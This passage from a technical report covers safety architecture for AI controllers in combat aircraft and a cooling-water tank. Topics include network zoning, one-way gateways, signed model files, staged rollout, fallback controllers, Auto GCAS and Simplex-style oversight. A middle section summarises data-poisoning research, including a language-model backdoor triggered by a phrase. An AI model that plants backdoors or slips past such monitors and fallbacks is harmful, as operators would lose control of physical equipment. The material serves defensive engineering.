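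DARPA's later programmes mostly try to make these methods cheaper and easier to apply. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, published by DARPA, says HACMS showed that the technology already works on military vehicles. DARPA (2024) lists nine current programmes that use formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind seL4. One of them, PROVERS, aims to help ordinary software engineers design software that is easier to prove correct. It also aims to help them repair the proofs when the code changes, because a proof applies only to the version of the code it was written for. Another, Assured Micropatching, aims to fix old software whose source code may be missing. These programmes extend the method, but a HACMS-style attack on an aircraft with an AI pilot would be a more relevant test.

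### The Air Force's A-GRA standard

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the standard that separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy on the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that a consortium including the Air Force developed A-GRA and a software kit for companies that write AI pilots. The aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for joining the two layers.

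A-GRA mainly standardises the interface. Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, call it a "platform agnostic messaging standard". Their briefing also lists the aircraft among the adopters of UCI, a related standard for command messages. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) defines the messages but leaves the hardware, operating system, encoding and transmission method to each programme. Two aircraft could therefore exchange the same UCI messages while one runs its AI pilot on a separate computer and the other runs it as an ordinary process on the same computer as the autopilot.

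The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) promises "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components, but it does so when describing a sister standard for mission systems. How strongly each aircraft isolates its AI pilot depends on the manufacturer's design, which the public documents do not describe.

The U.S. Air Force's claims about airworthiness also differ. *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, which announced the publication of both standards, promises rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". For A-GRA, Liu and Noble claim only "reduced airworthiness impacts". Their claim is more plausible because a new AI pilot may fly the aircraft closer to its limits, or for longer, than the old one did, even if the flight software stays the same.

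### What the 2026 flights showed

In February 2026 a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with Sidekick, an AI pilot made by Collins Aerospace. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) says an operator on the ground sent the commands and the aircraft carried them out.

The YFQ-44A switched AI pilots in flight on 24 February. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril's own software, Lattice, then repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* adds that the Air Force was not then considering Lattice for this first group of aircraft. General Atomics had already switched AI pilots in flight on an older drone, the MQ-20, in 2025.

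These flights show that software from different companies can direct the same aircraft through a common interface, and that the aircraft can switch between them in flight, but not that any AI pilot can move to any aircraft at short notice. The U.S. Air Force's web page *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* claims that software can move between platforms "in hours rather than months". A Shield AI executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integration with a new platform takes weeks. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the two companies' engineers worked together for several months before the February flight, with many simulations and tests on real hardware. The first pairing on a new type of aircraft may well take longer than later ones, but the claim of hours has the least public evidence of the three.

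The companies had also tested few of the possible pairings. When the YFQ-44A made its switch, Shield AI had flown the General Atomics aircraft only in simulation. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that both aircraft won production contracts in June. With six vendors in the autonomy pool, the number of possible pairings has grown to 12, and each will need its own integration tests.

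The flights show little about security, because everyone involved wanted them to succeed. The Air Force and the companies describe no attempt to make an AI pilot send malformed messages, flood the interface or order a dangerous manoeuvre. In June 2026, Liu and Noble still listed error handling among the high-priority objectives for flight tests. A test comparable to HACMS would give a red team full control of the mission software and several weeks to try to disturb the flight software. It would be especially useful because the Air Force plans frequent updates from several suppliers, and an attacker who compromises any one supplier could get hostile code onto the aircraft.

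The autopilot fault that destroyed a YFQ-42A in April 2026 was in the flight software (*YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). General Atomics corrected the software, and flights resumed after about six weeks. The case for rapid mission updates assumes that the flight software is stable, but on this aircraft it was still changing. After each change, engineers need to check again that the aircraft responds to commands in the way its AI pilots were designed to handle.

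## Controlling what enters and leaves the control network

Even on its own computer, the tank's optimiser needs readings from the plant to choose a target level, and the controller has to receive that target. The supplier also sends a new model file a few times a year. An attacker can try to reach the plant through any of these exchanges, and each needs different controls.

### Zones and conduits

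IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones joined by conduits. A zone groups equipment by risk (International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC). A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share the same security requirements (International Society of Automation, ISA, 2020). Designers mark out the zones and conduits, assess the risk to each one, and set its target security level.

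Security levels run from 1 to 4 and describe the threat a zone must withstand, from accidental harm to an attack by a well-funded team. They are separate from SILs, so a high SIL does not imply a high security level.

The tank could have these zones and data flows:

```
PROTECTION ZONE    monitor, its own level sensor, shut-off valve
     |
     | status only
     v
CONTROL ZONE       controller, level sensor, inlet valve, operator's screen
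     |         ^
     | readings| target level
     v         |
BUFFER ZONE        copy of the readings, set-point gateway
     |         ^
     | readings| target level
     v         |
OPTIMISER ZONE     AI optimiser  <---- electricity prices (from outside)
               ^
               | tested model files
TEST ZONE          staging server, simulated tank
               ^
               | signed model files
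OUTSIDE            model supplier
```

The buffer zone, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), keeps the optimiser and the controller from connecting directly. The protection zone accepts no messages, so an intruder who controls the rest of the network still can't switch off the overflow protection remotely.

The optimiser could also run inside the control zone. It would then keep working when outside links failed, and its recommendations would not have to cross a boundary. But the control zone would have to admit model files, price data, the supplier's support staff and a lot of software that the controller does not need. An optimiser outside the zone sends it only one number. A local controller with a built-in model still needs new model files brought into the control zone, and engineers should treat those files as strictly as changes to the control program.

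### Sending measurements out

The simplest way to supply the optimiser with data is to give it an account on the control network and let it read whatever it needs. This standing access lets data scientists add a measurement without asking the plant's engineers. But the firewall must then always accept connections from the optimiser, so anyone who takes over the optimiser has a permanent route into the control network.

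With push-based transfer, a computer inside the control network sends selected readings to the buffer zone, and the optimiser reads the copy. In its December 2025 guidance, CISA prefers this arrangement, or one in which an intermediary passes on the data, because it keeps the AI system from becoming a persistent attack path into the plant. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, applies the same idea to all connections, recommending that each one start from inside the control network so that the firewall needs no openings for incoming connections.

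Push-based transfer can expose the plant to attack, because most network connections carry replies even when the plant starts them. An attacker who controls the receiving computer can send back a malformed reply to try to exploit a bug in the plant's software.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, closes this route in hardware. A typical design has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other side, so no configuration mistake can let data travel back. The sender gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, so it has to number its messages to let the receiver detect gaps. Many protocols also require replies, so each side needs extra software to act as the other end of the connection. NCSC suggests considering such hardware for high-risk or high-threat sites. For a water tank, a well-maintained firewall that allows only outgoing connections may be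 enough.

Pushed readings are always slightly old. If the plant sends them once a minute, the level may change by up to 0.3 m between readings. This hardly matters when the optimiser chooses a target every half hour and the controller uses its own live sensor, but it would matter a great deal if the optimiser set the valve every second.

A one-way gateway that only lets data out protects the plant from interference, but it does not keep the plant's data secret. CISA warns that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack, and that a model trained on short-lived measurements may retain information about them for much longer. CISA prioritises protecting network diagrams, control logic and safety information, which stay useful to an attacker for years. The tank's optimiser needs the level, the flows and the pumps' power use, but none of this longer-lived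 information.

### Getting recommendations back

Once the optimiser's recommendations have to return electronically, the one-way gateway no longer isolates the plant. It still blocks attacks through the outbound link, but an attacker who controls the optimiser can reach the plant through the return link.

Adding a second one-way gateway for the return traffic does not solve the problem, because the gateways control only the direction of traffic and don't check whether messages are safe. NCSC calls it an "anti-pattern" to install one in each direction and leave software on the trusted side to process the untrusted content, because a bug in that software would let an attacker in. Where the risk justifies it, designers can use a cross-domain solution, a set of controls built for one particular data flow, with hardware that checks the structure of each message. Messages that contain only one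 number are among the easiest to check.

The tank's designers have three ways to return a recommendation:

| Route | Main advantage | What an attacker who controls the optimiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator entry | No electronic path into the control network | Display misleading recommendations |
| Checked set-point channel | Works around the clock without staff | Request any level from 1.5 to 4.0 m, within the rate limit |
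| Direct writing | Fast enough for second-by-second control | Change any value the connection can reach |

With operator entry, the optimiser shows its recommendation on a separate screen and a person types it into the control system. This keeps the full benefit of the one-way gateway, but the work is tedious. A target every half hour means 17,520 entries a year, and if the operator mistypes one in 1,000, about 18 will be wrong. The controller should therefore apply its range and rate limits to operators' entries as well. If someone types 3.8 instead of 2.8, the range check will accept it, but the limit of 0.5 m per change will usually catch it.

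A checked set-point channel uses the message checks from the command interface. The controller opens a connection to the gateway in the buffer zone and keeps it open, so new targets arrive promptly without incoming connections. The gateway rejects any message that does not match the expected format. The controller then repeats the checks because the gateway is more exposed. An attacker who has taken over the optimiser could still move the target from 1.5 to 4.0 m in five steps, but this would take at least 80 minutes. It would waste electricity and wear out the pumps, but it would not overflow the tank unless something else failed.

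Direct writing lets the AI service change values in the controller through an industrial protocol. Many of these protocols have no authentication. In basic Modbus, for example, any device that can reach the controller can change any of its writable values. A firewall that understands the protocol can limit the AI service to changing a single value, which makes direct writing more like a checked channel.

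NCSC advises that analytics systems should observe and analyse but have no direct control over plant equipment. This excludes direct writing. A strict reading might also exclude the checked channel, although the conventional controller still determines how the valve moves. For the tank, the checked channel looks like the best choice, because the controller can handle even the worst request it can carry. Operator entry makes more sense where changes are rare and a bad one would do serious damage.

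### Zero trust inside the plant

Boundaries between zones do little against an attacker who is already inside a zone. Designers of a zero trust system assume that an intruder has already got in. The system therefore checks each request, and no user or device gains access merely by being on the internal network.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) sets out how plants can apply this approach. When it released the guide, CISA (2026) said that plants are becoming more connected and that groups such as Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China, try to gain and keep access to control systems.

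The agencies consider applying office security methods to a plant unchanged neither reasonable nor feasible. Old devices may not support logins, and a routine network scan can knock one offline. Operators also need emergency access that no security system can block. The guide therefore recommends putting controls around equipment that cannot protect itself, such as a single well-secured computer that all remote users must connect through.

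The tank's optimiser should have its own identity, with permission to read a few measurements and write one target. The office login system should have no authority in the control network, because attackers often steal office passwords first. The supplier's engineers should get access only during agreed maintenance periods, and the plant should record what they do.

CISA usually prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. A forged target can do more harm than a stolen one, and encryption can add delays or stop communication when a certificate expires. Signing can also interrupt communication if the controller rejects messages with expired certificates, but the controller's timeout handles this.

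### Does segmentation limit intrusions?

Segmentation, the division of a network into zones, is standard advice, but the public evidence for it consists largely of individual incidents. In May 2021 ransomware disabled business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution, although US agencies found no sign that the ransomware had reached the control network. Segmentation may have stopped it, but the attackers wanted a ransom and may never have tried to reach the control network.

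Other attackers have crossed such boundaries. In December 2015 intruders stole passwords from the office networks of Ukrainian electricity distributors, logged in to the control networks through remote-access connections, and cut power to about 225,000 customers. In 2017 attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers through an engineer's workstation.

Boundaries can also be weaker than the plant's diagrams show. In 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard searched a critical-infrastructure organisation's network for intruders. They found none, but found that its office and control systems were poorly separated.

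These cases show how segmentation fails, but they are weak evidence of how often it works, because an attack that stops at the boundary rarely becomes public. Plants with good segmentation also tend to take other precautions, so a lower rate of incidents would not prove that segmentation was the reason. CISA calls segmentation one of the most effective controls for plants but gives no figures, and adds that it "is not foolproof". The HACMS tests provide stronger evidence, but they covered partitions inside an aircraft's computer, not a plant's network.

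The case for segmentation rests mostly on the engineering logic that an attacker cannot use a connection that does not exist. This is a good reason to remove connections, but an assessor cannot use it to calculate how much safer the plant becomes.

### What a signed model file proves

A model file can pass through every permitted channel and still be harmful. With some formats, loading the file can run code hidden inside it. Plants should accept only formats that store only a model's numbers and structure, and should load even those files on a test system first.

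Two kinds of record help the owner see what a file contains. A bill of materials lists the software components in a product, so when someone discovers a flaw in a component, the owner can tell whether the optimiser uses it. CISA advises plant owners to require this list from suppliers, along with details of where the AI models come from and where they run. A provenance record describes how a particular model was made, including its training data, code, settings and test results. If technicians discover that the tank's level sensor gave false readings from March to May, these records show which models were trained on them.

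A digital signature protects the file itself. The supplier's software calculates a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The plant recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the supplier's secret key signed exactly this file.

Nobody can tell from the signature how the supplier made the model. If an attacker alters some of the training data and the supplier unknowingly trains a new model on it, the supplier's signature on the poisoned model will still be valid. If the plant signed each reading as soon as it was recorded, the supplier could detect later changes to the data, but not readings that were already false.

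An old model also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known fault. To prevent this, the supplier can include a version number in the signed file, and the plant's software should accept a number lower than the installed model's only when authorised staff approve it.

### Experiments on data poisoning

Recent experiments show that poisoning can affect the optimiser, the monitor and the language model in a composite system. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that when engineers design a controller from recorded plant data, altered records can lead them to one that makes the real plant unstable. The attacker does not need a model of the plant or knowledge of the design method, and the altered records can still look like data from a plausible plant. The proof covers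 linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and the team tested the attack only in simulation.

Screening the data used to design a controller may not reveal that they have been poisoned. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) shows that an attacker can degrade a controller without changing the data's anomaly score, which measures how unusual the data look.

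Anomaly detectors can perform much worse if their training data contains attacks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant and mixed recordings of attacks into the examples meant to be normal. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The detector that did best on clean data dropped from 0.88 to 0.44 when the added attack data equalled 1 per cent of the clean training data. Four simpler detectors lost less than 0.07 in their worst tests, but their scores on clean data were lower, between 0.73 and 0.81.

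A designer might reasonably give up a few points of performance on clean data for that stability, particularly since mislabelled archives can cause the same contamination without an attacker. But the experiment used one dataset and assumed that clean data was available for setting the alarm thresholds. Results could be worse at a plant whose whole archive is contaminated.

A small number of poisoned training documents can corrupt a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest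 models' training data. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

Keeping untrusted text to a small share of the training data therefore offers little protection. Further training on clean data did weaken one type of backdoor, a fault that appears only when its trigger is present. The models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simpler fault than one such as leaving a single military unit out of a summary.

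### Releasing a new model in stages

The plant should give a new model authority gradually, because signatures and data screening can miss a poisoned or otherwise bad model. CISA recommends starting on test equipment, then moving to more realistic systems outside production, and only then to the live plant. For the tank, the new model first controls a simulated tank through a copy of the real controller.

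The new model then runs in parallel with the old one, receiving live data but having no authority. Engineers compare the two sets of recommendations. This costs little and can reveal a wrong unit or a missing input, but it takes time to reveal rare errors. In 30 days the model makes 1,440 recommendations. If one in 1,000 is bad and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is

0.999^1440 ≈ 0.24,

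or about one in four. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes about nine weeks. Even then, a dry summer reveals little about the model's behaviour in winter storms, and a poisoned model may behave normally throughout.

Parallel running would probably also miss the instability that Digge and colleagues describe. If the new model overcorrects, each of its targets would cause a larger swing in the level than the last, but the level stays steady while the old model controls the tank. The simulated tank can reveal these swings if engineers built it from the real tank's dimensions and pump data instead of the same altered records.

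After parallel running, the new model can first take control within narrower limits, such as 2.0 to 3.0 m, and later over the full range. Each model change also needs its own tests of the whole system. CISA advises plants to have engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review every change. These steps make updates slower than in an office, but the delay is acceptable because the plant loses only some electricity savings.

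The owner loses most of these controls if the optimiser runs in the supplier's cloud and the supplier can change the model at will. The contract should let the owner stay on a tested version, refuse an update and switch the AI off.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one causes problems. CISA recommends making a full backup immediately before and after every configuration change, and regularly testing that the backups work. A backup of an AI system has to include both the model and the software that prepares the model's inputs. It also has to match the equipment currently installed, because an older model may misread data from a replacement sensor.

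The previous version may not be safe either, because it may have learned from the same poisoned data. The provenance record shows which version came before the first suspect data. If there is no such version, the owner can withdraw the optimiser's authority and let the conventional controller hold the tank at 2.5 m while the supplier trains a new model.

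## Designing the fallback controller

When the owner withdraws the optimiser's authority, the conventional controller that holds the tank at 2.5 m takes over as the fallback. A simple controller that closes the inlet valve before the tank overflows provides a second, more drastic fallback. To design either one, engineers choose a safe state, find the conditions from which the fallback can still reach it, and make sure the takeover starts early enough.

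### Choosing the safe state

| Safe state | Example | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A pump switches off | Something downstream needs the flow |
| Hold | A drone circles, or a valve keeps its position | Fuel runs out or conditions change |
| Return | The tank goes back to 2.5 m, or a drone flies home | The route or the navigation fails |
| Continue at reduced performance | Fixed rules run a cooling plant | Demand exceeds what the simple rules can handle |

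Stopping suits a pump because a stopped pump stays stopped without any further decisions or sensor readings.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that cars and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft in flight has to keep moving, for example by circling in clear air. It can circle safely only while its fuel lasts, so the fallback controller eventually has to land it. Garmin's Autoland does this for light aircraft. In its first use in a real emergency, described in AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), it engaged automatically after a loss of cabin pressure and landed a twin turboprop near Denver. The two pilots were conscious but let it finish the flight because of icing, cloud and mountains.

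A power grid can't just stop, because generation has to match demand from moment to moment. A generator that shuts down to protect itself leaves the others with more to supply. In August 2019, a wind farm and a gas power station in England both lost output within seconds of a lightning strike. The grid's frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the system. If an AI that schedules generators fails, a better fallback than shutting them down is to keep the last approved schedule while each generator's own speed controller corrects small imbalances. If demand then changes substantially, a simpler scheduling program has to take over.

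Some systems need a sequence of safe states. Suppose the tank feeds a cooling circuit that draws 0.2 cubic metres a second and needs a level of at least 1.0 m. If the fallback closes the inlet at 4.6 m, the tank holds 360 cubic metres above that minimum, enough for 30 minutes. Closing the valve is therefore safe only temporarily, and the fallback has to reopen it within that time and hold a level.

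### Finding the recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system within its safety limits. It excludes some states that are within those limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

A car braking steadily at a rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*a*. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², that is 25 m from 20 m/s and 100 m from 40 m/s. The recoverable set therefore depends on speed and distance together. Similarly, a tank at 4.8 m is safe with no net inflow, but at maximum net inflow it will overflow in 40 seconds, which is too soon for a valve that takes a minute to close.

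Simulation is the most direct way to test whether a state is recoverable. A computer simulates the system under the fallback from its present state and checks that it stays within the limits and ends in a state it can safely maintain, such as being at rest or circling. The computer can repeat this many times a second during operation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this approach on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 14 scenarios over five flights, their system kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them.

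However, a single simulated path covers only one possible outcome. A gust or a small modelling error can make the real aircraft deviate from it, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions may become more sensitive to such errors as the recovery gets longer. A designer can add a margin around the path or simulate the worst plausible conditions.

Reachable-set methods cover every disturbance within a range that engineers specify. Engineers either compute every state the system could reach under those disturbances, or work backwards from the danger to find every state from which the fallback cannot avoid it. For the tank, this takes one line of arithmetic, but the work grows very quickly with the number of quantities. A grid with 100 values for each quantity has 10,000 points for the tank's level and inflow, but 10^24 points for the 12 quantities in a standard model of an aircraft's motion.

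In the third method, engineers look for a Lyapunov function instead of following paths. This is a number calculated from the state that must keep falling while the fallback is in control. For example, friction keeps reducing the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, so a ball that starts without enough energy to reach the rim will never leave the bowl. For the tank, the function could be (*h* − 2.5)², where *h* is the level in metres. It equals 6.25 when the tank is full. If the fallback always moves the level towards 2.5 m, the function keeps falling, so a level that starts below 5.0 m stays below it.

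This simple proof fails because the valve takes time to close, and until it does, the level and the function can keep rising. The engineers have to include the valve's position in the function or allow for the delay separately. Lyapunov functions are also hard to find for complicated systems, and a proof based on one often covers only part of the true recoverable set, so the fallback takes over earlier than it needs to.

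A falling function doesn't guarantee a prompt recovery either. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) therefore requires the function to fall by at least a set fraction at each step, and also looks for the largest region the fallback can protect. If the function falls by 10 per cent every second, for example, it drops below 1 per cent of its starting value in 44 seconds. The method works on linear approximations of a system, which become less accurate far from its normal operating point, and an emergency may well push the system that far.

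### The latest moment for takeover

For the tank, the calculation begins with everything that must happen before the inflow stops. The monitor samples the level every 5 seconds, so a dangerous level can go unnoticed for that long. Deciding and sending the command take another 5 seconds, and the valve takes 60 seconds to close. At the maximum rate of rise, the level can increase by

(5 s + 5 s + 60 s) × 0.005 m/s = 0.35 m.

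The sensor may also read up to 0.05 m too low. Takeover must therefore begin when the reading reaches

5.00 m − 0.35 m − 0.05 m = 4.60 m.

This assumes that water keeps entering at the full rate until the valve is completely shut. If the net inflow fell steadily as the valve closed, the level would rise by 0.15 m during closure instead of 0.30 m. But many valves pass most of their flow until they are nearly shut, so designers should not count on the smaller rise without measuring it.

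A slower valve lowers the takeover level:

| Valve closure | Total time | Rise in level | Takeover level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 70 s | 0.35 m | 4.60 m |
| 120 s | 130 s | 0.65 m | 4.30 m |
| 180 s | 190 s | 0.95 m | 4.00 m |

The optimiser may choose targets up to 4.0 m. With the three-minute valve, the fallback would have to take over at a level within that range, and ordinary ripples would cause false trips. The owner would have to lower the 4.0 m limit or buy a faster valve.

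Closing a valve very quickly is also dangerous, because stopping a long column of moving water sends a pressure wave back up the pipe. For water moving at 2 m/s and a wave speed of 1,000 m/s, a sudden stop raises the pressure by about 20 bar, enough to burst some pipes. In a pipe 1 km long, any closure within about 2 seconds causes the full pressure rise. The fallback controller must therefore close the valve in time to protect the tank, but slowly enough not to damage the pipe.

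### Auto GCAS

The best-known fallback of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies a fighter away from the ground. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it, and it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented or unconscious. Such accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

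In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* explains the calculation for a version intended for light aircraft, and the fighter system follows the same general logic. The software constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its escape now, from its position, speed, bank angle and weight, and from the wind. For each point on that path, it looks up the highest ground within a circle that allows for error in the predicted position. It adds a height buffer for errors in the navigation, the aircraft model and the terrain map, and for the height lost while the computers calculate and communicate. If any point on the path is lower than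 that ground plus the buffer, the software triggers the escape. The buffer does the same job as the tank's allowances for sensor error and delay.

The light-aircraft version predicts the paths for climbing straight ahead, climbing left and climbing right. It waits until all three would dip below the buffer, then flies the one that stayed clear of it longest. The F-16 version uses a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, which is easier to verify in advance and familiar to pilots.

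The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came last. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the order:

1. Do no harm: never put the aircraft or pilot in danger, for instance by exceeding the aircraft's limits.
2. Do not interfere: let the pilot fly low, fight and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so, and they would then lose all protection. In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

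A takeover this late leaves little room for a pilot's corrections. A presentation from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes a test director who saw a 0.3-second override add hundreds of feet to the height lost. The system in service still has an override, so the designers accepted some loss of protection to leave the pilot in charge.

The test record is good but limited. By 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. That result is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 in 560, and even this estimate holds only if the tests resembled real emergencies. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground, but this figure is an expected capability rather than a measured result.

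By the latest count, the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported these figures on 2 December, citing the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, who also announced that Israel's F-16s will get the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures. The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

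Counting saves involves judgement. The F-22 uses a simpler version of the system with a fixed minimum altitude. Lockheed Martin counts one save on that aircraft and the Air Force Safety Center counts three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

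Auto GCAS backs up human pilots, so its record supports using an independent fallback but doesn't show how well one would work with AI. The VISTA flights also had a human pilot. Human pilots seldom fly towards the ground by mistake, and they fear doing so. An AI pilot, like the tank's optimiser, might come to rely on the protection and trigger it far more often than F-16 pilots have.

### How fallbacks fail

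A fallback can fail along with the AI if they share equipment. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a stored terrain map. If an AI pilot navigated by the same GPS receiver, one false signal could steer it towards a mountain and also make the fallback check the wrong part of the map. The same applies to shared power. If one supply feeds the cooling tank's monitor and its valve motor, a power cut can leave the inlet open with no way to close it. A spring that shuts the valve when the power fails would prevent this, but the tank would then also need a backup supply of water.

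A fallback that nobody exercises can deteriorate unnoticed. Suppose dirt has slowed the tank's valve from 60 seconds to 90. A technician who checks only that the valve moves will pass it, but the level can now rise by 0.50 m after the reading reaches 4.60 m, and the tank overflows even if the sensor is exact. Technicians should time a full closure and compare it with the figure in the takeover calculation. Moving the valve only part of the way interrupts the supply less and can reveal a jam, but it doesn't measure the full closing time. The loss of the YFQ-42A, whose autopilot had flown little, suggests that fallback software needs regular use too.

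Handover can itself cause a jolt. Many conventional controllers add up past errors and respond to the total. If the tank's controller keeps adding up errors while the optimiser moves the valve directly, the total can grow very large because the controller's commands have no effect. When the controller takes over, it may throw the valve fully open or shut. To prevent this, designers make the waiting controller track the valve's actual position, so that its first command matches that position.

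Another remedy is to hand over gradually. The system that Singletary and colleagues flew mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre. The pilot has full control far from any limit, and the backup's share grows as the aircraft approaches a limit. A gradual handover uses up some of the margin because it has to start earlier than an abrupt one, and at 4.60 m there is no time left for a gradual handover in the tank.

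The recoverable set is also valid only for the equipment the engineers analysed. If the owner adds a pump that raises the maximum net inflow to 0.7 cubic metres a second, the level can rise by 0.49 m in 70 seconds and takeover must begin at 4.46 m. Damage can also change the set. A fighter with a damaged tail may be unable to pull 5 g, so it may hit the ground even if recovery starts at the usual height.

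Auto GCAS switches itself off after some faults. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a failed navigation system, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Switching off is reasonable when a pilot is still flying. An aircraft flown by AI would be left with only the untrusted controller, so it needs another response when the fallback is unavailable, such as climbing away from the ground and returning home. In the tank, if the valve fails its test, the system should withdraw the optimiser's authority and lower the level until someone repairs the valve.

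### Learned control in cooling and chemical plants

Industrial plants provide a more direct test, because some already let AI control equipment with a conventional system as backup. Google began using a model to recommend data-centre cooling settings in 2016, and reported energy savings of up to 40 per cent. In 2018 it let the AI apply the settings itself. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose settings it predicted would save energy within the operators' limits. The local control system then checked the settings again before applying them.

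If the AI broke a constraint or an operator switched it off, the site's conventional rules took over, and Google designed the transfer to be smooth. These rules are a reduced-performance fallback because they use more electricity, but they still keep the servers cool. Cooling also changes slowly, so the fallback has far more time to take over than one in a fighter aircraft.

Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent in 2018, but that figure is now dated. In a later test with the building-systems company Trane, which Google and DeepMind described in 2022, two commercial sites saved about 9 and 13 per cent. Neither result shows how much of Google's own cooling is controlled by AI today. In its 2018 announcement, Google also did not report how often the ordinary rules had to take over, which would be more useful for judging the fallback than the energy savings.

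In early 2022, an AI from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, controlled valves on a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI in 2023 after about a year of use. In 2025, Yokogawa and Aramco announced that several such AI controllers were working at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

The 35-day trial showed that the AI could run the column, but it didn't test the fallback because there were no interventions. The column also lacked the kind of fallback that Google had. Operators had been moving these valves by hand because conventional controllers could not do the job well enough, so withdrawing the AI meant giving the work back to people, who need to stay in practice. A designer in that position could build a simpler automatic fallback that only brings the column to a steady state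 and holds it there, without having to make good product.

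## Deciding when to overrule the AI

A fallback controller protects the tank only if it takes over in time. In the Simplex architecture, a switch passes on the AI's commands but hands control to the fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover it. A safety filter intervenes less, changing an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe. Both methods matter most when no conventional controller stands between the AI and the equipment, so in this section the optimiser sets the tank's inflow directly.

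### One cycle of the Simplex architecture

The tank's monitor checks the level every 5 seconds. Suppose it reads 4.50 m and the optimiser commands maximum inflow.

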